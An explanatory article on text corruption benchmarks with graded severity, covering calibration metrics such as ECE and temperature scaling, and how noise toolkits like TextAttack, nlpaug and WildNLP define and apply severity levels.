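# Text corruption benchmarks with graded severity, and what they show about model calibration

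## What a corruption benchmark is and how calibration is measured

A text corruption benchmark tests how a language model copes with damaged input. Its builders take a test set whose correct answers they know, put errors such as typos into the text by a fixed rule, and compare the model's answers on the clean and the damaged versions. In a graded benchmark they do this at several fixed strengths, or severities. Suppose that the task is to decide whether a film review is positive or negative, and that the rule swaps two neighbouring letters in a set share of the words:

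| Words with a typo | Text |
|---|---|
| none | The acting was superb and the ending left everyone smiling. |
| 10% | The acting was superb and the edning left everyone smiling. |
| 20% | The acting was supreb and the edning left everyone smiling. |
| 30% | The acting was supreb and the edning left everyone smilign. |

Each line keeps the typos of the line above and adds one, so the corruption is nested. All four lines are plainly positive reviews, so the edits are also label-preserving, meaning that the original answer is still correct.

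At each typo rate, an evaluator runs the model over the whole test set, perhaps several thousand reviews, and records its accuracy and confidence. Accuracy is the share of reviews that the model classifies correctly, and confidence is the probability it gives to the answer it chooses. Calibration is the agreement between confidence and the share of answers that are correct at that confidence. A graded suite lets the evaluator plot calibration against the amount of damage. Accuracy usually falls as the typo rate rises, and anyone who relies on the model needs to know whether confidence falls too. For example, a company might let the model file every review on which its confidence is at least 90% and send the rest to a human reader. If accuracy on those confident answers falls from 95% to 70% while confidence stays the same, the model will misfile 30% of those reviews without a human checking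 them.

The plot is useful only if swapped letters affect a model in roughly the same way as people's real spelling mistakes. The calibration metric must also stay meaningful when the model is close to guessing, as it may well be at the highest severities.

### The image benchmark that set the pattern

Text corruption benchmarks follow a design from computer vision. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a damaged copy of the ImageNet validation images. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs sorted into a thousand classes of object. ImageNet-C has fifteen types of corruption in four groups: noise, blur, weather (snow, frost, fog, brightness) and digital faults such as pixelation and JPEG compression. Each type comes at five severities, which makes 75 damaged versions of the same test set.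 Where possible, the damage also varies between images at the same severity, so that no two photographs have the same fog.

The benchmark measures average-case damage. For a classifier $f$, a set of corruptions $C$ and images $x$ with labels $y$, corruption robustness is

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\left[P\left(f(c(x)) = y\right)\right],$$

the chance of a correct answer after a corruption drawn at random. Research on adversarial attacks asks for a minimum instead, $\min_{\|\delta\| < b} P(f(x+\delta) = y)$, where an attacker who studies the classifier picks the worst change $\delta$ within a small budget $b$. In the film review, an attacker would hunt for the single swap that turns the verdict negative. A corruption suite picks its words by chance, and its results therefore bear on careless writing and offer no assurance about hostile writing.

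Hendrycks and Dietterich also discouraged researchers from training on the test corruptions, because a good score would then overstate how well the network handles corruptions it was not trained on. Earlier experiments had found that a network fine-tuned (trained further) on one kind of blur did not learn to handle other kinds. Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied four extra corruption types for use during development, including Gaussian blur and speckle noise.

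Some corruptions are harder than others, since fog hides an object more than a change of brightness does. To put the types on one footing, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's errors by those of a reference model, AlexNet, the first convolutional network to win the ImageNet challenge. With $E_{s,c}^f$ as the error rate of classifier $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the Corruption Error is

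$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}.$$

The mCE is the mean Corruption Error over the fifteen corruption types. The Relative Corruption Error first subtracts each network's clean error from every term, so it compares only how much accuracy each network loses. In an invented example, AlexNet gets 44% of the clean images wrong, and 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90% at the five severities, while a newer network gets 24% wrong on clean images and then 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70%. The newer network's Corruption Error is 250/350, about 71%, which looks like a gain in robustness. Its Relative Corruption Error is 130/130, or 100%, because it keeps its 20-point advantage but loses exactly as much accuracy as AlexNet. Real results have shown a similar pattern. ResNet-50, a much more accurate network than AlexNet, reached an mCE of 76.7% and a relative mCE of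 105.0%.

Both figures sum over the five severities, so they don't show how performance declines as severity increases. For calibration, that pattern is the interesting part, and recent work tends to report it. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026), a study of models that take images and text together, also uses graded corruptions but reports results for each severity. An error at the highest severity isn't evidence that a model is fragile if a person couldn't identify the object either. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer a vision model's internal representations, leaves out severity 5 of ImageNet-C because the damage often hides the object.

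### Confidence, calibration and the metrics

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, gave the definitions in the form that benchmark studies still use. A classifier with $K$ classes computes a raw score, or logit, $z_k$ for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one,

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(z_j)},$$

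and the confidence $\hat{P}$ is the largest of them. With $\hat{Y}$ as the predicted class and $Y$ as the correct one, perfect calibration means

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \in [0,1].$$

Of all the answers with a confidence of 0.8, exactly 80% are correct.

Evaluators cannot check this at every value of $p$ with a finite test set, so they sort the predictions into bins by confidence. A reliability diagram plots the accuracy in each bin against confidence. The points for a perfectly calibrated model lie on the diagonal, and those for an overconfident model lie below it. The diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds, so a large gap from the diagonal may come from a handful of predictions.

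The expected calibration error, or ECE, takes that into account. It is the average gap between accuracy and confidence, with each bin $B_m$ weighted by its share of the $n$ predictions:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Take 100 news articles that a model has sorted into five topics, and three bins of equal width:

| Confidence bin | Articles | Mean confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
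|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 1/3 | 10 | 0.30 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 30 | 0.50 | 12 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| above 2/3 | 60 | 0.90 | 45 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

The ECE is 0.13. The difference between the model's mean confidence (72%) and its overall accuracy (61%) is only 0.11, because underconfidence in the lowest bin partly offsets the overconfidence in the other bins. This doesn't happen in the ECE because the formula takes the absolute value of each bin's difference.

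The choice of bins affects the result. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) used 100 bins with equal numbers of predictions, and notes that estimators of ECE can be strongly biased. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) adds that binning makes the metric sensitive to small test sets. ECE values are therefore hard to compare across papers, though trends within one paper are more reliable. A low ECE also doesn't prove that a model is useful. A model that returns the overall class frequencies for every input is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish between inputs.

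The Brier score needs no bins. For each example it takes the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the true outcome, with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and then averages over the $N$ examples:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\,(p_{nk} - y_{nk})^2.$$

The Brier score runs from 0 to 2, and lower is better. It equals uncertainty minus resolution plus reliability. Uncertainty depends only on the class frequencies. Resolution measures how well the model's probabilities separate cases with different outcomes. Reliability measures miscalibration, so lower is better despite the name.

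Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. Unlike ECE, the Brier score and NLL are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probabilities. The Brier score and NLL differ most on confident mistakes. With two classes, a wrong answer at 90% confidence has a Brier score of 1.62 and an NLL of 2.30, and at 99% confidence these rise to 1.96 and 4.61. The Brier score cannot exceed 2, while NLL has no upper limit, so a few very confident errors can dominate its average.

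Temperature scaling is the standard fix for poor calibration. It divides all the logits by one number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence and one below 1 raises it. For example, with two classes and logits of 2 and 0, raising $T$ from 1 to 2 lowers the confidence from 0.88 to 0.73. Accuracy stays the same because the division never changes which logit is largest. Engineers choose the $T$ that gives the lowest NLL on labelled examples from outside the training set.

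In experiments by Guo and colleagues, temperature scaling cut the ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3% on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in a hundred classes. The improvements on text were smaller. ECE fell from 6.6% to 1.8% on positive and negative film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, and from 8.0% to 4.1% on a set of newsgroup posts. On Reuters news articles, where the model was already well calibrated, it rose slightly from 0.85% to 0.91%. Temperature scaling assumes that the examples used to fit $T$ come from the same distribution as later inputs, an assumption that a corruption suite deliberately breaks.

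### Calibration plotted against severity

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, combined corruption benchmarks with calibration measurement. They trained networks on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10 (small images in ten classes), applied the corruptions of Hendrycks and Dietterich to the test images, and plotted ECE against severity. They used sixteen types of corruption, one more than the standard fifteen. For each method and severity, a box plot summarises the sixteen ECE values. The box marks the quartiles, and the whiskers extend to the best and worst corruption types. The plot shows whether calibration worsens with severity and how much that depends on the type of corruption, which a single average would not show.

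They compared the plain network with several methods for getting better probabilities. Temperature scaling used only clean validation data. Dropout switches off random units at prediction time and averages over many passes. An ensemble averages ten networks that start training from different random weights. Stochastic variational inference (SVI) learns a distribution over each weight instead of a single value. Two variants that need less computation apply dropout or SVI only to the last layer. The ECE values below summarise all the corrupted versions of each dataset. A quarter of those versions have an ECE above the upper quartile.

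| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |
| SVI | 0.064 | 0.187 | – | – |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.071 | 0.123 |
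| Last-layer SVI | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.106 | 0.148 |

On both datasets accuracy and calibration got worse as severity rose. Temperature scaling gave a low ECE on clean and lightly damaged images, and then its ECE climbed steeply. It still beat the plain network on these images, so "temperature scaling fails under shift" is too blunt a summary of this result. Calibration on clean data simply did not carry over to damaged data, and ensembles held up much better. (A warning for anyone who reuses the Brier scores: the formula in the paper divides by the number of classes, but the reported values cannot have been divided that way. With ImageNet's thousand classes the maximum would be 0.002, and the reported medians lie near 0.7.)

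Ovadia and colleagues also tested models that predict whether a user clicks on an online advertisement. They used the Criteo data, which consist of 37 million advertisements, each with 26 categorical features. They replaced each categorical feature with a random new token at a fixed probability, which served as the severity. This is close in form to damaging a set share of the words in a sentence. In this experiment, temperature scaling made calibration worse, with a median ECE of 0.113 against 0.097 for the plain network.

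A temperature fitted on clean data does not adjust to the severity of the corruption. If the network grows more overconfident at each severity level, the right $T$ also rises, and the clean-data value corrects less of the error. According to the study of small vision-language models, temperature scaling also cannot create a signal that separates right answers from wrong ones, since it only redistributes probability.

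Part of what the 2019 experiments found depended on the networks of the time, 20-layer and 50-layer ResNets. Minderer and colleagues repeated the test on 180 image models from 16 families. Calibration error still generally rose with the severity of ImageNet-C, but for some newer families it rose so slowly that the loss of accuracy was probably the larger practical problem. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) reports models in which the trend reversed. ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, three recent image networks, are underconfident on clean images, and their ECE falls as severity rises. This is hardly a useful improvement, because ECE falls only as corruption lowers accuracy towards a confidence that was too low to begin with.

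The same mechanism can make temperature scaling worsen calibration on corrupted data. If a model is underconfident on clean data, temperature scaling raises its confidence, which removes the underconfidence that would have offset the overconfidence caused by corruption. For EVA, Hekler and colleagues measured an ECE 0.018 higher with temperature scaling than without it at severity 4, and 0.034 higher at severity 5.

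Other recent results are closer to those from 2019. In *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026), calibration error on corrupted CIFAR-100 images rises steadily with severity for every method compared. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models for satellite and other geospatial data, fitted the temperature on clean images and then added cloud. At severity 3, one model's ECE was 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after. Scaling could also affect the metrics differently, making ECE worse by severity 4 while still improving NLL at severity 5.

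ECE rises steadily with severity only in some models, so the pattern can't be assumed for a new one. The finding that a temperature fitted on clean data is unreliable has held up across all these studies. Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models on eight tasks with real changes of scanner, location or population, and found that ensembling was still among the most effective ways to keep models calibrated under shift. They used real changes because most earlier studies of calibration under shift had relied on a few synthetic corruption sets, and findings on synthetic corruption do not always hold for realistic shifts. Findings on program-generated typos may not hold for real typos either.

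The text experiment by Ovadia and colleagues had no typos and no severity scale. They trained an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, on ten of the twenty topics in the 20 Newsgroups collection, where it reached 95.5% accuracy. For shifted text they used posts from the other ten topics, and for text from outside the collection they used passages from the One Billion Word Benchmark. The correct topic for these texts was not among the ten the model could choose, so the only good response was low confidence. Ensembles did best at this, and temperature scaling barely raised the model's uncertainty on posts from the other ten topics. The experiment tests whether a model can recognise unfamiliar subject matter, but it doesn't measure how calibration changes when the spelling gets worse and the subject and correct answer stay the same.

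### What text lacks

A program can add noise of any strength to a photograph, and the five severities of ImageNet-C are five preset strengths. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, point out that corruption of the same strength can affect images differently. The same increase in brightness makes objects harder to see in a bright photograph and easier to see in a dark one. They therefore measured severity with Visual Information Fidelity (VIF), which estimates how much of the original image's visual information survives in the corrupted one. Their scale, $\max(0, 1 - \mathrm{VIF})$, runs from 0 (no visible loss) to 1 (total loss). The ImageNet-C presets left much of this range untested. Shen and colleagues also used the scale to compare the networks with 7,718 human participants, and no network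 matched people over the whole range.

The severity of text corruption can't be varied continuously, because the smallest possible edit is one character. A ten-word review can have typos in 10% or 20% of its words but not in 15%, and in a five-word review, 10% is only half a word. The realised severity, which is the share of the text a corruption program actually changes, can therefore differ from the program's setting.

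The same number of edits can do very different amounts of damage. "Supreb" is still easy to read as "superb", but one wrong letter can turn "This film is not worth seeing" into "This film is now worth seeing", which reverses the correct answer and leaves no visible error. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2021), a survey of the field, lists the discreteness of text among its main differences from images. It notes that small changes to an image can be invisible, while changes to text are nearly always perceptible, so researchers have to argue that the meaning survived. The survey cites a check of several common methods for altering text, in which a significant portion of the altered examples had lost their original label or left human raters in disagreement.

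One way around the problem is to perturb the embeddings, the vectors that represent words inside a model, instead of the text. Vectors can be changed by any amount, but most points between two word vectors correspond to no word, and *The King is Naked* (2021) argues on related grounds that robustness in this continuous sense is in general ill-posed for language. Replacing actual words may also change the task that the sentence poses. *PerturbScore* (2023) observes that researchers working on text have rarely studied how discrete edits correlate with continuous perturbations. Without a known correlation, a severity of 30% is only the share of words that a program was set to change, and how much harder the text has become must be measured separately.

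## How text corruption toolkits generate and grade noise

Several free toolkits can corrupt a test set at a strength the user chooses. They introduce different kinds of errors, and their strength settings measure different things, so a setting of 20% in one toolkit can damage the text far more than 20% in another.

### A library with one severity setting

*corrupted-text* (Weiss and Tonella, 2022) is a Python library with much the same aim as ImageNet-C. It produces everyday errors that do not depend on the model under test, and a single number between 0 and 1 sets their severity. The library builds a list of common words from texts the user supplies, then picks words in the test set at random and applies one of four corruptions to each. One of the four uses WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. The examples in the table are invented.

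| Corruption | What the program puts in | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bad autocorrection | a common word with similar spelling | plot → pilot |
| Bad autocompletion | a common word with the same first letters, at least three | performance → perfect |
| Bad synonym | a WordNet synonym, whatever the context | cast (of actors) → mould |
| Typo | a random letter in place of one letter | scene → scqne |

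The program never corrupts the same word twice, so severity is roughly the share of words it changes. This is only approximate because some attempts at autocompletion fail, and some synonyms contain several words, which makes the text longer.

The library's documentation gives the accuracy of a simple transformer (the type of network behind current language models) that classifies IMDB film reviews as positive or negative:

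| Severity | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | .87 | .81 | .78 | .75 | .71 | .66 | .64 |

The model's accuracy fell 6 points over the first tenth of the scale and only 3 over the next two tenths. The decline then sped up again, with a loss of 5 points between 0.7 and 0.9. IMDB has equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, so guessing would score .50. At full severity, when the program tries to change every word, the model still scored 14 points above that, probably because reviews are long and many of the changes are harmless. For example, a typo in "the" matters little, and a synonym for "dreadful" may be just as negative.

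The curve combines all four corruptions, so it can't show which of them lowered accuracy. It also has no error bars, and it plots only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the model's confidence fell too.

### Toolkits with many kinds of error

*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland et al., 2020) builds adversarial attacks from four interchangeable parts. A transformation proposes edits, constraints rule some of them out, a goal function defines success, such as a changed prediction, and a search method looks for edits that achieve it. Random corruption needs only the transformation and the constraints, so the framework's augmentation module lists the allowed edits and picks among them at random. The module comes with ready-made combinations, called recipes. A calibration benchmark for fine-tuned classifiers later used TextAttack to generate its noise.

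The CharSwap recipe makes typos by swapping two adjacent letters, replacing a letter with a random one, deleting a letter or inserting one. The WordNet recipe replaces words with synonyms. The Embedding recipe also replaces words, but chooses among up to 50 candidates with similar vectors and accepts only those with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction.

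EDA (Easy Data Augmentation) replaces words with synonyms, inserts synonyms, deletes words and changes word order. TextAttack's code runs these operations separately and then samples from the results, so each corrupted text contains only one type of change. If an evaluator requests one version per text, the test set becomes a random mixture in which one review may be missing words and the next may have words out of order.

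In all four recipes the program changes no word twice and leaves stop words alone. Stop words are very common words such as "the" and "of". The command-line guide, TextAttack's *Augmenter Recipes CommandLine Use*, describes a setting of 0.1 as altering 10% of each example's words. The exact rule is in TextAttack's *Augmenter Class*, the code that the recipes share. For a text of $n$ words and a setting $p$, the target is

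$$\max\bigl(\lfloor p\,n \rfloor,\ 1\bigr)$$

changed words, where the brackets mean rounding down. In a nine-word sentence, settings of 10% and 20% both give one changed word (11%), and 30% gives two (22%). A model that scores the same at 10% and 20% on such sentences has not withstood any additional noise.

Stop words count towards $n$ even though the program never alters them. If six words of a 12-word sentence are stop words, a setting of 20% puts typos into two of the other six, a third of the words that carry most of the meaning. The program stops when it runs out of words it can change, so the realised severity for this sentence can't exceed 50%, even at higher settings.

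Rychalska, Basaj and colleagues (2019) developed WildNLP, an older toolkit with eleven types of corruption, which they call aspects. In *Models in the Wild*, they tested models on question answering, sentiment, named entity recognition (finding the names of people, places and organisations) and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). High accuracy on clean text did not guarantee robustness, although newer word representations that take context into account helped.

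According to WildNLP's *Aspects* documentation, the keyboard aspect replaces letters with their neighbours on a QWERTY keyboard. It has two settings, the percentage of words to change and the percentage of characters to change in each of those words, which default to 1% and 10%. It always changes at least one word and at least one character in that word, so a 1% setting changes one word in a 12-word sentence, or about 8%.

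Some aspects have no strength setting, so an evaluator can switch them on or off but can't plot performance against severity. One replaces every word on Wikipedia's list of commonly misspelled words. Another masks a letter in every word on a list of negative words, which are the most useful words to a sentiment classifier. The amount of damage depends on how many listed words a text contains.

nlpaug is a data augmentation library with a similar pair of settings. By default nlpaug changes 30% of the words and 30% of the characters in each, and it ignores words of fewer than four characters. It also has a default maximum of ten words per text, which matters a great deal for long texts. IMDB reviews average 233 words. Settings of 10%, 20% and 30% ought to change about 23, 47 and 70 words, but with the default maximum the program changes ten each time, about 4%. The resulting accuracy curve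 would be flat for a reason that has nothing to do with the model. LangCheck, a package for testing language model output that passes texts on to nlpaug, removes these maximums by default.

The keyboard function in TextFlint, a robustness toolkit from Fudan University, has a default strength of 20%, with a minimum of one and a maximum of ten. *NL-Augmenter* (2021) describes a crowd-sourced collection of transformations, which alter texts, and filters, which select subsets of a dataset. Because different people wrote the transformations, the same strength setting may not mean the same thing in each, and an evaluator who combines several has to put them on a common scale first.

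### What a severity of 20% can mean

The toolkits described so far mostly count words. Others count characters. In niacin, another augmentation package, the keyboard function gives each character a fixed chance of a typo, and the default is 1%. A setting of 20% would be drastic, since a five-letter word would then escape damage with a probability of only $0.8^5$, or 33%. augmenty also gives each character a chance but allows at most one swap per word. With a chance of $p$ at every letter except the last, a word of $L$ letters gets a swap with probability

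$$1-(1-p)^{L-1}.$$

At $p = 0.2$, the chance that a word is corrupted is 36% for a three-letter word and 79% for an eight-letter word. Longer words are corrupted more often, and in most texts they also tend to be the informative ones. In textacy's *Data Augmentation* module, one argument can set either a maximum number of edits or a probability.

The next table shows three ways to apply 20% corruption to the sentence "The new phone has a bright screen but its battery dies quickly", which has 12 words and 51 letters. The last column gives the character edit distance as a share of the 51 letters. This distance is the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the original into the corrupted version.

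| Meaning of 20% | Corrupted sentence | Words damaged | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the words, rounded down, one swap in each | The new phone has a brihgt screen but its battrey dies quickly | 2 (17%) | 4 (8%) |
| 20% chance at each letter, at most one swap per word | Teh new phoen has a brihgt screne but ist battrey dies quickly | 6 (50%) | 12 (24%) |
| 20% of the letters, replaced by keyboard neighbours | Thw new phpne has a btighr scrern but ots bsttwry diea quicjly | 8 (67%) | 10 (20%) |

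The number of damaged words varies by a factor of four. The order of the last two rows depends on the measure. The version that gives each letter a chance of being corrupted damages fewer words but has a larger edit distance, because swapping two letters counts as two substitutions.

Preligens Lab's package textnoisr has a single setting, a target character error rate, which is the character edit distance divided by the length of the text. Each insertion, deletion or substitution adds one to the distance. Swapping two adjacent letters usually adds two, as in "STEAM" and "STEMA", but adds nothing if the letters are the same, as in the middle of "letter". textnoisr therefore adjusts the probability of a swap, with a further correction factor of 1.052 for English because letters in real language do not follow each other at random. The measured rate approaches the target over a whole dataset,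 but the rate for a single sentence can be well above or below it.

Some researchers corrupt a fixed number of words per text instead of a fixed share. In *Benchmarking Popular Classification Models' Robustness to Random and Targeted Corruptions*, Desai, Tamilselvam and colleagues (2020) corrupted 1, 3, 5 or 8 words per text with spelling errors, stray characters or synonyms. Their four datasets have very different text lengths. Eight words are 44% of an average text in SST2 (single-sentence film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank) but about 3% of an average IMDB review. When they deleted eight random words in a preliminary test, the accuracy of FastText, a simple and fast classifier, fell from 86.7% to 76.4% on SST2 and from 87.3% to 86.3% on IMDB. Most of that difference probably comes from text length, so these results can't show that SST2 models are more fragile.

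Tokens are another unit. A token may be a word or punctuation mark, or one of the pieces a language model's tokeniser splits the text into. In the second case, a rare word counts as several tokens, and the same corruption percentage can select different words for different models.

An evaluator can avoid much of this confusion with a few lines of code that compare the clean and corrupted texts and report the realised severity in words and in characters.

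### Why equal numbers of edits do unequal damage

Even at the same realised severity, the effect on accuracy depends heavily on which words the program corrupts. Desai and colleagues compared deleting random words with deleting words chosen by LIME, which estimates how much each word contributed to a model's prediction. When they deleted eight random words from Yelp reviews, the accuracy of a bidirectional LSTM (one that reads the text in both directions) fell from 96.6% to 94.1%. When they deleted the eight words LIME ranked highest, it fell to 87.5%. The difference was much smaller for FastText, which scored 90.4% with random deletion and 89.8% with targeted deletion. Targeted corruption makes models harder to compare, because LIME ranks words differently for each model and the models are then tested on different text.

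Spelling errors also have an effect that depends on the tokeniser, which splits text into entries from a fixed vocabulary. The model learns a vector for each entry in training. A common word often has its own entry, but if one letter is wrong, the word no longer matches that entry and the tokeniser splits it into smaller pieces that may have little to do with its meaning.

In *Can Pretrained Language Models Derive Correct Semantics from Corrupt Subwords under Noise?*, Li, Liu and Gao (2023) measured how misspellings affect BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, three widely used language models from 2018 and 2019. They took adjectives with a clear positive or negative meaning and made one typo in the middle of each, either by swapping letters or by hitting a neighbouring key. They also collected stretched spellings such as "hilariousss" from tweets. They then compared each model's vectors for the clean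 and noisy forms by cosine similarity and checked whether a classifier still recognised the word as positive or negative. They used only words that the classifier got right when spelled correctly, so accuracy on the clean words was 100%.

| What happens to the original tokens | Example | Share of typos | Similarity to the clean word | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word was a single token, now lost | tasty → ta, aa, sty | 36% | 0.29 | 56% |
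| The word had several tokens, all lost | s, tun → stu, nn | 14% | 0.41 | 65% |
| Some tokens survive | effect, iveness → efe, ect, iveness | 49% | 0.58 | 80% |
| All tokens survive and others join them | hil, ario, us → hil, ario, us, s, s | – | 0.69 | 91% |

For comparison, the average similarity between a clean word and the unrelated word "the" was 0.69, so a typo in a word with its own token moved BERT's vector further from the original than an unrelated word would have. Accuracy with these typos was close to the 50% expected from guessing between two equally frequent classes. RoBERTa and ALBERT also did much better when some of the tokens survived, although RoBERTa's accuracy was lowest for words that had lost several tokens. The more new tokens a misspelling added, the less the vector resembled that of the clean word.

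Two typos that look equally minor to a person can affect a model very differently, and words with their own token, often the familiar ones, can be the most vulnerable. Models with different vocabularies also split text into tokens at different places, so the same corrupted file is not equally hard for two such models in this respect.

These were isolated words, but a sentence also gives a model context. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) ran damaged prompts through larger language models, replaced the internal activations at chosen positions with those from the clean prompt, and measured how much the score of the correct answer changed. In early layers, replacing activations at the damaged words changed the score most. In later layers, the largest effect was at undamaged words, and finally at the position where the model produces its answer. This is consistent with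 the idea that models use surrounding words to compensate for a damaged one, which would reduce the effect of broken tokens.

### Keeping the correct answer correct

A corruption suite scores a model's answers on damaged texts against the original labels, so its edits must be label-preserving. A typo can change the correct label without leaving a visible error, as when "not worth seeing" becomes "now worth seeing". Synonym replacement can also change it. A program that ignores context may replace "terrific" with "terrifying", an older meaning of the word, and turn a favourable review of a comedy into an unfavourable one.

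Such cases distort calibration as well as accuracy. Take a two-class task in which a model answers a share $a$ of the texts correctly as they now stand, and suppose that the edits have reversed the true answer in a share $q$ of them. If the reversals are unrelated to the model's mistakes, the measured accuracy is

$$a' = a(1-q) + (1-a)\,q.$$

With $a = 0.95$ and $q = 0.05$, the measured accuracy is 0.905. A perfectly calibrated model with 95% confidence would appear overconfident by 4.5 points because of errors in the test set. If reversals become more common at higher severities, as they probably do, this false overconfidence also grows and looks like a real effect of noise.

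Changing a number can change the correct answer to a question. For example, hitting a neighbouring key can turn a loan of 1500 dollars into one of 1600. The default settings of nlpaug and TextFlint allow changes to digits, while LangCheck excludes them. TextFlint also has a separate function that changes numbers on purpose. For a task in which a model decides whether two sentences match, the documentation pairs "Every people has two hands" with a sentence about five hands and labels the pair 0. Because this function is meant to change the answer, an evaluator must not count its examples as noise.

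Multiple-choice questions add another difficulty, because a typo in an answer option can turn it into a different option or prevent the scoring program from recognising the model's answer. Garg and Beck divide each prompt into three parts and corrupt only the middle one. They protect the answer options and labels such as "Question", and in reading comprehension they also protect the words in the passage that contain the answer. They delete words, replace them with function words, shuffle the letters inside words or insert irrelevant sentences, at rates from 10% to 100%.

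Garg and Beck call all of this label-preserving, which is questionable at the top of the scale. 100% deletion removes every unprotected word in the middle part. The original answer is still on the list, but a person could hardly work it out from what remains. Low accuracy at that level doesn't show that a model is fragile, just as it doesn't for the unrecognisable images at severity 5 of ImageNet-C.

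The most direct safeguard is to read the corrupted texts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations* (2021) describes doing this for three word-level methods whose edits could change the meaning. The researchers corrected labels and removed unsuitable texts until they had 200 examples per dataset. They used all the character-level edits without checking them, so a change like "not" to "now" could have gone unnoticed. Reading every text is impractical for a large suite, but reading a sample from each severity would give an estimate of $q$.

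Replacing words with synonyms can also make a text easier, so a higher severity setting doesn't necessarily mean a harder text. Desai and colleagues expected synonyms to preserve meaning almost always, but in one case the LSTM's accuracy on SST2 rose by 4.8% as they replaced more words. They suggest that some synonyms expressed the sentiment more clearly than the original words.

### Random draws and nested versions

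The choice of words is random, so two runs at the same setting give different test sets. In one example in the documentation, TextAttack deletes one letter from "What I cannot create, I do not understand" five times. It deletes a letter from "create" twice and from "understand", "not" and "What" once each. If a task depends on the sentence's meaning, a typo in "not" could matter more than one in "What".

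If an evaluator draws the words independently at each severity, some texts will have harmless typos at 20% and damaging ones at 10%. Accuracy on those texts goes up as severity rises. Nested corruption largely avoids this because the stronger version keeps all the edits of the weaker one. The gain in precision can be worked out. Let $b$ be the share of texts that the model gets right at the lower severity and wrong at the higher one, and let $c$ be the share that change in the other direction. Over $N$ texts, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is

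$$\sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b-c)^2}{N}}.$$

Suppose accuracy on 1,000 texts falls by 2 points. With independent draws, perhaps 7% of the texts go from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right, which gives the fall a standard error of 1.1 points. With nested draws, the shares might be 3% and 1%, and the standard error would be 0.6 points. The 2-point fall would then be more than three standard errors instead of less than two.

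Nesting is easy to program. The evaluator assigns each word a typo and a random number between 0 and 1, keeps both the same at every severity, and at a severity of 20% inserts the typos of all words whose number is below 0.2. The toolkits do not offer nesting as a standard option, but some can produce it. In TextAttack, the severity setting only determines when the program stops adding edits, so an evaluator who resets the random seed (the number that fixes the sequence of random choices) before every text should get nested versions. Setting the seed only once, at the start of the run, is not enough, because the stronger version uses more random numbers on the first text and every later text then gets different edits.

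Nested curves are smoother, but the points on a curve can all be wrong in the same direction. If the first few typos happen to hit important words, they stay in the text at every severity and lower the whole curve. Repeating the procedure with several seeds and reporting the spread addresses this problem. Desai and colleagues averaged three random runs. WildNLP uses seed 42 by default, which makes results reproducible but also makes it easy to publish a single draw without noticing.

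Every point on the curve should also use the same texts. In their deletion experiment, Desai and colleagues skipped any text for which LIME had returned fewer than $n$ usable words. At $n = 8$ this removes many of the short reviews in SST2, and the remaining reviews may be easier or harder than those at $n = 1$. This selection could account for part of the difference between the two points.

### Tuning the generator to a measured error rate

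Most suites set severity in round numbers that no one derived from real writing. According to *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts* (2021), which introduced the KaziText tool, researchers had until then set noise levels arbitrarily. A 2026 study chose its levels to match the error rates of language learners and made sure the generator produced them.

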